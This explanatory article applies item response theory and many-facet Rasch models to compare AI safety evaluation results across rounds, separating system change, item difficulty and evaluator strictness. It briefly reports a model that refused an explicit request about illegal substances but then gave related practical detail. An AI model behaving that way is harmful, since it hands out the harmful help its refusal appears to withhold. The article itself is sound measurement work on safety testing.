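# Measuring how safe AI systems are across evaluation rounds when the standard for failure changes

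## The measurement problem and its terms

Developers and outside testers check language models for safety before a release, after an update, and again when a successor is introduced. They send the model prompts, many of which ask for something harmful, and decide which responses count as failures. People compare failure rates over time to see whether AI systems are getting safer. This comparison requires a constant standard for failure, but the people, rules and programs that judge the responses keep changing. Educational testing has long had a similar problem, because exam questions differ from year to year and some examiners mark more harshly than others. One of its main statistical tools, item response theory, estimates the test-taker's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to safety tests.

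Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 prompts and marks 47 of the responses as failures. Some months later the developer runs another test of 1,000 prompts and marks 76, so the failure rate has risen from 4.7% to 7.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since two samples of this size from an unchanged process would differ by at least this much in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons.

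When a system fails more often in a second test than in the first, the system may have changed, perhaps because an update made it more willing to help with harmful requests. The evaluator may have become stricter, so that answers that passed the first test would fail the second. Or the prompts may have become harder, because the testers replaced blunt requests with subtler ones. These changes can also occur together. For example, the system may have improved while the standard rose faster. The failure counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because each count is a single total that depends on the system, the prompts and the evaluator.

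Published safety tests have changed in this way. In its safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it was moving from its standard test set to a deliberately harder one and told readers to expect lower scores. Anthropic updated its test of surveillance-related requests for Claude Sonnet 5 to follow "evolving threat vectors", but still described the model's overall performance as comparable to its predecessor's. In security testing, the test items can differ between systems within a single study. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that average attack success rates are not a reliable way to compare two models, because the evaluator often adapts the prompts to the model under attack.

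Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports figures close to the invented ones. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, the new model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, against 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. That is about 53 failures per 1,000 against 37. Anthropic traces most of the gap to requests about illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail, so the gap reflects a real behaviour. But Anthropic also describes its grading as deliberately conservative and notes that the figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Comparing the Opus 5 figure from its launch document with the new Fable 5.1 figure would therefore mean comparing two versions of the test as well as two models.

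Safety benchmarks drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing, according to Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. It also calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing among other things a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. Such comparisons between two rates are valid only if both rates were measured against the same standard. If the standard has become stricter, a system that has improved can be held back, and if it has become looser, a worse system can be let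 through.

### Items, evaluators and failure rates

An *item* is one test prompt or task given to a system, and a *round* is one occasion on which testers run systems on items and score the responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats the outcome of any round as a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and a score in each cell. The chapter counts an agent's model and scaffold as one system because the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and steers its steps, contributes a good deal to the result. A system prompt can also change which model scores higher. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 without one, but with the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer site, it scored 99.53% against 98.54% for Opus 5.

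The *evaluator* is the person, classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or language model that decides whether a response is a failure. A language model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues brought together use evaluators ranging from a simple search for set phrases to LLM judges, so a "failure" on one benchmark can be quite different from a failure on another.

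The *observed failure rate* is the share of responses that the evaluator marked as failures in a round, here 4.7% in the first and 7.6% in the second. The *underlying failure rate* is the share of failures expected on a stated set of items under a stated, unchanging standard. The analyst has to choose that standard, and applying the first round's standard to both rounds may give different results from applying the second's.

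*Severity* is how strict an evaluator is. A more severe evaluator marks more responses as failures. The term comes from the study of human examiners, where Linacre's many-facet Rasch model (1989) estimates the strictness of each rater alongside the difficulty of each item. Researchers now fit the same model to ratings by machines. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives every human and LLM rater of a set of text summaries a severity, with higher values for stricter raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which deals with hate speech labels, uses the term in the opposite direction. There, a rater with high severity is reluctant to apply the label and so makes fewer marks against the text.

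### How a standard moves

Severity is a single number, but different kinds of change can raise it, the plainest being a change in the written rule. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations, and the updated criteria count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful even when the response does not complete the request. Anthropic also introduced sixteen new scenarios, each generating ten conversations, so a comparison with the retired test would mix the effects of the new rule with those of the new scenarios.

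An evaluator can also apply the same rule more strictly. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) cites *Selmouni v. France* (1999), in which the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had earlier classed as inhuman and degrading treatment might in future count as torture, because a rising standard of protection called for greater firmness. The wording of the treaty's ban on torture had not changed. In AI evaluations, a change of grader can have this effect unintentionally, since a newer model may read the same instructions more strictly, or more leniently, than the old one. In a test of how well safeguards resist an automated attacker, Anthropic upgraded one of its graders to a newer model, removed two tasks and added seven. It reran the test on four of its models, so their results can be compared with one another but not with the figures it had published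 before.

Reported failures can also rise because the evaluator looks harder. Fariss argues that this happened in the human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, as the organisations gathered more and better information over the decades and gained access to more witnesses and prison sites. An AI evaluator does something similar when it starts reading an agent's whole record of actions instead of only the final answer. In the invented case, suppose that 80 of the 1,000 responses break the rule in both rounds. An evaluator who catches 59% of them reports 47 failures, and one who catches 95% reports 76, even though the system, the items and the rule are the same.

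How to interpret the older figure depends on which of these events occurred. If the rule changed, 47 is still the correct count under the old rule, but that rule is no longer used. If the evaluator only started to look harder, 47 was always too low and 76 is closer to the true count. A stricter application of an unchanged rule falls between these cases, because people can reasonably disagree about which reading of the rule was right. A severity estimate does not separate the three. It may be enough to put a trend on a common scale, but it cannot show which round's standard deserves more trust.

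### Safety as a latent trait

A *latent trait* is a property that nobody observes directly and that analysts infer from the behaviour it makes more or less likely. Mathematical ability is the classic example: an examiner sees right and wrong answers and infers the ability. For safety tests the trait is the *safety level*, written θ, and a safe response plays the part of a correct answer. Each item has a *difficulty*, b, which is how hard the item makes it for a system to respond safely. Both sit on the same scale. The simplest model that connects them is the Rasch model:

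P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a safe response depends only on the gap between θ and b. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when θ is one unit above b, and 95% when θ is three units above b.

The scale is naturally read in *log-odds*, also called logits. The odds of a safe response are its probability divided by the probability of a failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the first round, the evaluator passed 953 responses and failed 47, so the odds were about 20.3 to 1 and the log-odds were 3.01. In the second, the split was 924 to 76, so the odds were about 12.2 to 1 and the log-odds were 2.50, a drop of 0.51. The size of such a drop is hard to see in percentages because its effect on them depends on the starting point. Here it adds 29 failures per 1,000 responses, but it would add 125 for a system that already failed half the time.

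Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of a safe response equal θ − b. Subtracting one system's log-odds from another's on the same item cancels b and leaves only the difference in θ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that this allows comparisons between systems that answered different items, provided the model fits and somebody has already estimated the difficulties. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius. Adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a system at 3 is not twice as safe as one at 1.5. Two rounds analysed separately therefore have separate zeros, and putting them on one scale requires a further step, which psychometricians call *linking*.

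Some items separate safe systems from unsafe ones better than others do. The two-parameter model allows for this with a *discrimination*, a, for each item:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a system's θ rises from b to half a unit above b, its chance of a safe response rises from 50% to 73% on an item with a = 2, but only to 56% on an item with a = 0.5. Setting a to 1 for every item gives the Rasch model. Researchers disagree on whether the extra parameter is worth including. Truong and colleagues found no gain from it across 22 datasets and 172 language models, but suspected that they had too few models to estimate it well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and their statistical tests rejected the equal-discrimination model on all eight. This later result seems the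 better guide for safety items.

Neither formula accounts for the evaluator. The many-facet model does so by subtracting the evaluator's severity, s, so that the log-odds that the evaluator passes a response become θ − b − s. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all items within a round are equally difficult and that b and s are zero in the first round. Each later row then gives a different history for the second round.

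| | θ | b | s | θ − b − s | Expected failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 3.01 | 0 | 0 | 3.01 | 47 |
| Less safe system | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 76 |
| Harder items | 3.01 | 0.51 | 0 | 2.50 | 76 |
| Stricter evaluator | 3.01 | 0 | 0.51 | 2.50 | 76 |
| Safer system, much stricter evaluator | 3.51 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 76 |

The second round gives one number, 2.50, but the model has three unknowns. Ten thousand more responses of the same kind would make the 2.50 more precise but would not separate the unknowns. Separating them requires something that stays fixed between the rounds, such as an *anchor set* of unchanged items or stored responses.

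The formulas also rest on assumptions that are all doubtful in AI evaluations. They assume that one trait governs the response to every item, so that a single θ describes each system, and that each item keeps its difficulty and discrimination from round to round. They also assume that responses are independent given θ, meaning that once an analyst knows the safety level, a failure on one item gives no further information about the next. This is doubtful when many items share a template. Commonly used many-facet models also assume that each rater's severity stays constant, whatever the order in which the responses arrive, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes in proposing an alternative. A constant-severity model fitted to both rounds with one s for the evaluator would rule out a stricter standard before the data were analyzed and attribute the whole drop to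 the system or the items.

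## Theory: estimating a failure rate with fixed item difficulties

If one evaluator applies one standard throughout and the difficulty of each item is already known, θ is the only one of the three unknowns behind a failure rate that remains, and the failures are enough to estimate it. Truong and colleagues do this in two phases, calibration and scoring. During calibration, a reference group of systems answers the items, and the analyst estimates each item's difficulty b from the results. During scoring, the analyst keeps those difficulties fixed and estimates only the θ of a new system. A θ of 2 means little to most readers, so the analyst then converts it back into a failure rate on a stated set of items.

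### Calibrating the items

An item that many reference systems fail is probably hard, but it might also be an ordinary item given to an unsafe group. The analyst therefore estimates the θ of every reference system and the b of every item together, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. The simplest, joint maximum likelihood, fits every θ and every b at once as separate unknowns. On a short test, its difficulty estimates stay biased however many systems are added, because each new system adds another unknown θ along with its answers. Truong and Koyejo consider this bias small for tests of more than 100 items. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids it by assuming that the θ values follow a bell curve and averaging over that curve.

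In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) applied the procedure to refusals of harmful requests. They built items by combining plain requests with jailbreak techniques, which are ways of wording a request to get around refusals. They ran each item 40 times on nine reference models and kept items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. Then they fitted the Rasch model, set the average θ of the nine models to zero, and held the item difficulties fixed when scoring new models.

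Freezing the item difficulties keeps the zero of the scale in place. An analyst who recalibrated the items in every round, setting the average θ of the current systems to zero each time, could miss a general improvement. If every system became safer by half a unit, the items would appear half a unit easier and the average θ would still be zero. With frozen difficulties, each system's θ would rise by half a unit.

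The frozen values are estimates, and their precision depends mainly on the number of reference systems. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had 77 models for three of its six safety benchmarks. With 77 systems, the standard error of b is about 0.23 for an item that every system fails half the time, and about 0.52 for an item that every system fails only 5% of the time. Safety tests have many items with such low failure rates because most current models refuse most harmful requests.

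*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated queries to one model can reduce noise but do not add independent respondents. Wang and colleagues collected 360 responses per item, enough to estimate precisely how their nine models behave. But if an item is unusually hard for a tenth model because of how its developer trained it, repeating queries to the other nine will not reveal that.

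Large reference groups give very stable difficulties. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) randomly split 1,000 open-weights models into two groups of 500 and used each group to calibrate the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. No safety calibration is nearly that large; Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 models. Because both MMLU groups came from the same population, the correlation shows that sampling noise was small but leaves open whether the difficulties would hold for models released later. Truong and Koyejo warn that AI capabilities, unlike human abilities, can change dramatically from one release to the next, which threatens the stability of a calibration.

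Errors in the frozen difficulties are most dangerous when they affect the items in one round but not those in another. If the analyst has underestimated the difficulty of a new batch by 0.3, every system tested only on that batch will get a θ that is 0.3 too low, and the systems will appear to have become less safe. An error common to all the items is harmless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and independent errors on single items largely cancel over a few hundred items.

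### Matching expected to observed failures

The table gives the chance, under the Rasch model, that a system with θ = 2 fails an item of difficulty −1, 0 or 1. It also gives the expected number of failures on two sets of 300 such items, one balanced and one with more hard items.

| Item difficulty (b) | Chance of failure | Balanced set: items | Balanced set: expected failures | Harder set: items | Harder set: expected failures |
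|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.7% | 100 | 4.7 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 11.9% | 100 | 11.9 | 100 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 100 | 26.9 | 150 | 40.3 |
| All items | | 300 | 43.6 (14.5%) | 300 | 54.6 (18.2%) |

The failure rate rises from 14.5% to 18.2% although the system is the same and θ has not moved. In practice, the analyst sees the failures and has to work backwards to θ. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the observed responses most probable. Write x = 1 for a safe response and x = 0 for a failure, and let P be the chance of a safe response to an item. The logarithm of the probability of all the responses is then a sum over the items:

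log L(θ) = Σ [ x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P) ]

For the Rasch model its slope is very simple:

slope = Σ (x − P) = expected failures − observed failures

The slope is zero at the top of the curve, so the best estimate is the θ at which the model's expected number of failures equals the number the evaluator marked. Suppose the system fails 44 items in the balanced set. The expected number of failures is 88.8 at θ = 1, 43.6 at θ = 2 and 18.5 at θ = 3, so the estimate is just below 2, at 1.99. Expected failures fall steadily as θ rises, so there is only one solution. If the system had instead failed 55 items in the harder set, the same calculation with that set's difficulties would also give 1.99.

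Under the Rasch model only the total number of failures matters for θ, once the analyst knows which items the system took. Statisticians call the total a *sufficient statistic*. When items differ in discrimination, each term in the slope carries the weight a:

Σ a (x − P) = 0

In the two-parameter model, a failure on a sharply discriminating item lowers θ more than a failure on a weakly discriminating one, so two systems with 44 failures each can get different estimates. Spagliardi and colleagues chose the model for this reason. Discrimination varies so widely among safety items that an unweighted count probably discards useful information. The drawback is that the model adds a second set of frozen values that can be wrong.

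The same model also gives the precision of θ. Each item contributes P(1 − P) of what statisticians call *Fisher information*, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. For the balanced set at θ = 2:

information = 100 × 0.045 + 100 × 0.105 + 100 × 0.197 ≈ 34.7

standard error = 1 / √34.7 ≈ 0.17

A 95% interval around θ = 2 therefore runs from about 1.67 to 2.33, which corresponds to failure rates between 18.8% and 11.1% on the balanced set. The harder set provides more information (42.3) and so gives a smaller standard error (0.15), because an item is most informative when the system has an even chance of failing it. Easy items provide little information, so the 1,000 prompts in the invented first round of testing, which had a failure rate of 4.7%, provide a total of about 45, not much more than the 300 harder items. All these standard errors are calculated as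 if the frozen difficulties were exact, so they understate the true uncertainty.

### Converting θ into a failure rate

To turn θ back into a rate, the analyst calculates the model's failure probability for every item in a stated set of N items and takes the average:

failure rate = (1/N) Σ (1 − P)

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent average of correct answers to estimate capability scores from as few as 50 questions per benchmark.

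The conversion lets the analyst compare systems that took different items. If System A has θ = 2 and takes the balanced set, and System B has θ = 2.3 and takes the harder set, their expected failure rates are 14.5% and 14.3%, so they look equally safe. But on the balanced set, System B's expected rate would be 11.4%. The conversion removes the effect of item difficulty but not the sampling noise. The standard error of the difference between the two θ estimates is about 0.24, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. With tests of this length, the gap would have to reach about 0.47 for an analyst to be reasonably confident that System B was safer.

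To turn a published θ into a failure rate, an analyst needs the list of item difficulties, not just their average. In the balanced set, the average b is 0. A system with θ = 2 fails 11.9% of items at that difficulty but 14.5% of the whole set, because the hard items raise the failure rate more than the easy items lower it.

The system need not have taken the stated set of items. Truong, Tu and colleagues also apply the formula to a second benchmark, using θ from the first and the item difficulties of the second, provided both benchmarks have the same measurement objective. Safety tests often don't meet that condition. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that comparisons of validity across safety benchmarks are ill-posed because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm and do not share a single underlying competence. One of their six benchmarks tests whether models refuse direct requests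 for harm, and another tests whether models know biology that could help someone build a weapon. A good θ on the refusal test is weak evidence about the biology test, since a model can refuse every direct request and still know the biology.

### Setting difficulty from outside

Frozen difficulties depend on the reference systems that produced them. An outside scale avoids this by taking difficulty from something other than the behaviour of AI systems. The best-known example concerns capability. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, model an AI agent's chance of success as:

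P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's ability is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls this the agent's *time horizon*. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a horizon of about 39 minutes. The formula matches the two-parameter model, with log t in place of b, except that the slope varies by agent instead of by item. Because the difficulties come from human times, the researchers can calculate each agent's horizon separately, and the scale does not shift when new agents appear.

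The method assumes that people have measured t well and that log t rises in step with the difficulty for an AI system. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Kwa and colleagues timed people on most tasks but relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of them. They counted only successful attempts, which probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since people often failed those. The times also depend on who does the tasks. On a few issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The staff needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but none of the AI models tried on that task completed it. The models' results on these issues matched the contractors' times better than the staff's.

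Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the time humans take on each task. Human time was a good predictor of difficulty overall, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend on an outside scale such as human time can speed up or slow down simply because the scale is uneven.

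Nguyen and Fithian propose a checklist that would apply to any outside scale. The tasks should represent what the analyst cares about, one number for the system and one for the task should describe the results well, and the outside measurement should have a clear meaning and be accurate. That measurement should also predict success, and equal steps on it should stand for equal steps in difficulty. They test only these last two conditions and assume the others. Even for capability, an outside scale that works in one field may fail in another. For example, they report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding.

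Safety evaluations have no obvious measure of difficulty comparable to human time. A person can decline a request for a poison recipe just as quickly when it is presented as part of a story, but the story may make a model much more likely to comply. Experts could rate how manipulative each prompt is, but somebody would have to check that the ratings predict failures. Truong and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a model trained to predict a question's difficulty from its text, which avoids running every new question on a large group of systems. They trained this predictor on existing systems' results, though, so it still has the limits of the reference group.

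### Linking tests through shared systems

Two tests with no items in common can still share a scale if some systems have taken both. In the simplest case, one system has log-odds of a safe response of 3.0 on Test X and 2.0 on Test Y, so Test Y is one unit harder. Another system that took only Test Y, with log-odds of 2.5, should then have log-odds of 3.5 on Test X. Psychometricians call this *common-person linking*. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used it to calibrate large capability benchmarks, fitting each subset of questions separately and then rescaling the results. This relied on several thousand models all having answered every question.

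Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had far patchier data. They combined 38 capability benchmarks and 179 models but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Their model gives each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to connect the benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a chain of other models and benchmarks, but every link adds some error.

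This approach assumes that one number describes a system on all the linked tests. Ho and colleagues say that this is not strictly true. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Linking the two tests mainly through Claude models would therefore make the coding test look too easy. A safety test could look too easy for the same reason if the systems used to link it to other tests had all been trained specifically against its jailbreaks.

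Difficulty is also hard to estimate when most scores are near the bottom or top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them and most of the data lay on the flat part of the curve. Safety tests tend to have the opposite problem, because nearly every system scores close to 100%. When all the linking systems pass 99% of both tests, a few failures determine how much harder one test appears than the other.

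Ho and colleagues also worked with average scores instead of individual responses, because only averages are published for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the results, even though the answers were the same. Many of their scores came from outside sources that did not test every model with the same scaffold. A system used to link two tests should be identical in both, because a change of scaffold would look like a change in difficulty.

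The systems used to link tests also have to remain available. Kwa and colleagues could not run the original GPT-3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they tested a replacement that the company advertised as equivalent. A safety evaluator who plans to link future tests this way would need to keep old systems running without updates, which is easier with downloadable weights than with a company's online service.

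### Rare failures

The estimates become fragile when failures are rare. On one benchmark of 1,000 human-written adversarial dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Their θ estimates for these models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart. The difference between 43 failures and one is real, but its size is hard to estimate precisely. If all the items were equally difficult, a second failure would lower the better model's log-odds by 0.7. With one failure in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

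With no failures at all, the matching step has no solution. The model would have to expect exactly zero failures, but every finite θ leaves some chance of failing, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The usual remedy is a *prior*, a distribution of plausible θ values that the analyst chooses before seeing the results. With a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the estimate for a system with no failures is the θ at which:

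expected failures = θ / σ²

The estimate is now finite, but it depends heavily on the choice of σ. Suppose a system passes all 300 items in the balanced set. With σ = 1, which Truong and Koyejo describe as the standard choice, θ is about 4.5 and the converted failure rate is 1.5%. With σ = 2, θ is about 5.7 and the rate is 0.5%. The data are the same, so the threefold difference comes entirely from the prior.

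For a perfect record it is more informative to report a bound. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p) to the power of 300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If a system has no failures in a set of trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, so 300 trials without a failure bound the rate at about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. On the balanced set, a failure rate of 1% corresponds to a θ of about 4.9. The estimate under the standard prior is 4.5, so the prior has pulled θ lower than the data alone would support at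 95% confidence.

The bound needs 300 independent trials, and repeated runs of the same item do not count as independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when AI systems attempted a METR task several times, the runs all ended the same way in 83% of cases, against about 60% if every run had been independent given the task's length. Suppose a safety tester runs 30 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. This still bounds the average failure rate on those 30 prompts near 1%, but it is much weaker evidence about other prompts of the same kind. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the tester has in effect made only 30 trials, and the bound for new prompts is about 9.5%. Prompts written from one template raise a similar problem.

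### From θ to failures in use

A θ from a test does not alone predict how often a system will fail once people are using it, because that also depends on what they ask. For example, the earlier system with θ = 2 fails on about 1 in 3,000 everyday requests with b = −6 and on half of skilled attacks with b = 2. If 1% of users' requests are these attacks and the rest are everyday ones, the overall failure rate is 0.53%, nearly all of it from the attacks. If the share of attacks rises to 2%, the rate nearly doubles to 1.03%. Replacing the system with a safer one, with θ = 2.5, would bring the rate down only to 0.78%, so users would still see failures more often than when attacks were 1% of requests.

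To predict failures in use, an analyst would need a sample of real requests with difficulties on the same scale as the test items. The test items are a poor guide to the difficulties of real requests. Wang and colleagues kept only items that at least one reference model sometimes failed, which makes sense for measuring θ but leaves out most of what people ask.

People who want a harmful answer can also try again. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 38% chance of at least one success. Truong and colleagues use the same formula in their work on scaling laws for the chance that a model solves a problem in several tries. For a determined attacker, 38% is an upper limit, because some versions of a request may fail every time and others may always work. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs tend to agree, which suggests that the true figure could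 be well below 38%.

The wording of test items can shift the results too. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, gave seven open language models the original and reworded versions of eight reasoning and language tasks. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave systematically higher or lower scores than the average over the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction varied from model to model, so no single correction would work. Jo and Wilson attribute this to benchmark authors, who tend to phrase all their questions in a similar way. If that phrasing raises a model's score by a constant amount, the results look the same as those of a more able model with no such advantage. Adding more questions in the same style would not help. They propose writing many natural rewordings of each question and averaging over them. Their tasks did not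 concern safety, but a refusal test written in one style has the same weakness, because a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in that style while still answering them when users phrase them differently.

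## Theory: separating a stricter evaluator from a less safe system

The calculations so far assumed that one evaluator applied one standard throughout. If the evaluator may have become stricter between rounds, the Rasch model needs the severity term s:

P(marked safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − s)))

For a system with θ = 3 and items with b = 0, the expected failure rate is 4.7% if s = 0 and 7.6% if s = 0.5, as in the two invented rounds. If the system had also improved to θ = 3.5, the rate would be back at 4.7%, and anyone comparing the two rounds would miss the improvement. A more lenient evaluator could hide a decline in the same way, since θ = 2.5 with s = −0.5 also gives 4.7%.

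### Why more data from the same rounds do not help

Suppose several systems, items and evaluators take part in the second round. When evaluator r marks system i's response to item j, the log-odds of a safe mark are θᵢ − bⱼ − sᵣ. Now add any constant c to every θ and every s in that round:

(θᵢ + c) − bⱼ − (sᵣ + c) = θᵢ − bⱼ − sᵣ

The constant cancels, so every probability in the round stays the same. Maximum likelihood compares parameter values only by how probable they make the observed marks, so it cannot choose between values of c. This is why a less safe system and a stricter evaluator fitted the 76 failures equally well in the earlier table. Adding systems, prompts or evaluators to the second round would not help, because an analyst could add the same c to all the new values. Statisticians call a model like this *unidentified*.

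The same thing happens if every item's difficulty may have moved, since θ and b can shift by the same amount without changing θ − b − s. An analyst who lets all three quantities change between rounds therefore cannot determine two constants, one for the evaluators and one for the items. The discrimination parameter a does not help, because it multiplies the whole of θ − b − s.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, give the result for two groups of test-takers. Their model lets every item be easier or harder for one group than for the other, and they show that a shift in all the items can produce the same data as a difference between the groups. They also cite a theorem that this is the only such ambiguity in their model when there are at least three items and the groups are very large. An analyst with two unlinked rounds of safety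 tests can therefore still learn which systems were safer than others within a round, and which items became harder relative to the rest. The analyst cannot learn how far the whole round moved, which is also the central question in the dispute over human rights trends.

Bayesian software returns an answer anyway, because it combines the data with priors. Suppose an analyst uses independent normal priors centred on zero for the change in θ and the change in s. The data determine only the combined drop of 0.51 in log-odds. If the two priors have the same standard deviation, the software splits the drop equally, and the system appears to have become about 0.26 less safe. If the prior for the change in severity has twice the standard deviation, the evaluator's share is 0.41 and the system's is 0.10. With both standard deviations set to 1, the 95% interval for the change in θ extends about 1.4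 units on either side of the estimate, even with unlimited data.

### Scoring the first round again

The most direct way to find the missing constant is to give the new evaluator the stored responses from the first round. The system, prompts and responses are unchanged, so any change in the number of failures comes from the evaluator. The table assumes that the two rounds used equally difficult items.

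| First-round failures under the new standard | Log-odds of a safe mark | Drop due to the evaluator | Drop due to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 2.75 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 76 | 2.50 | 0.51 | 0 |

If the new evaluator finds 76 failures in the earlier round's outputs, the stricter standard accounts for the whole rise from 47 to 76. If it finds 47, the whole rise is because the system became less safe. If it finds 60, each cause accounts for about half.

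The result with 60 failures could make the tester confident that the standard had become stricter, but not that the system had become less safe. Suppose the new evaluator fails the same 47 responses as the old one and 13 more. If the two were equally strict, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all 13 would go the same way only about once in 4,000 times. The evidence that the system changed comes from comparing 60 failures with 76 in two separate samples of 1,000 responses. An unchanged system would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

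If the old evaluator is still available, it can also mark the second round's responses. The model predicts that it would find about 60 failures there too, because removing the extra severity raises the log-odds from 2.50 to about 2.76. If it found 75 instead, the two evaluators would hardly differ on the new responses although they differed clearly on the old ones, so a single constant could not describe the change in standard.

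A second round with new items requires one more run, in which the old system answers the new items and the new evaluator marks them. Suppose this gives 68 failures. The tester has now changed one thing at a time:

| System | Items | Evaluator | Failures per 1,000 | Drop in log-odds from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 47 | |
| Old | Old | New | 60 | 0.26 |
| Old | New | New | 68 | 0.13 |
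| New | New | New | 76 | 0.12 |

### What can link the rounds

Stored responses are one of several possible links. Each link relies on an assumption that the original marks from the two rounds cannot confirm.

Re-scoring stored responses assumes that the evaluator's standard changed by the same amount for new responses as for old ones. This assumption could be wrong if newer systems fail in new ways, for example by refusing a request and then giving related practical detail, as Claude Fable 5.1 tended to do. If the old responses contain few cases like that, re-scoring them will not show how the standard for such cases has changed. Testers also need to have stored everything the new evaluator looks at. An evaluator who now reads an agent's whole record of actions cannot properly re-score a round if testers have only the final answers.

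The choice of stored responses also affects how precisely severity can be estimated. Under the Rasch model, about 180 responses with an even chance of failing give as much information about severity as 1,000 with a 4.7% chance. But using the old evaluator's ratings to pick borderline responses would be risky, because some of those ratings would be random errors. A different evaluator should select them.

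Evaluators who work in both rounds can link them if their standards stayed the same, but people's standards can change without their noticing. An LLM judge should be easier to hold constant, but only if its weights, instructions and settings don't change. In *Rating the Raters*, nine language models answered ten questions about how hateful a comment was. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less likely to choose more hateful ratings, cutting the odds of each step up the scale by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

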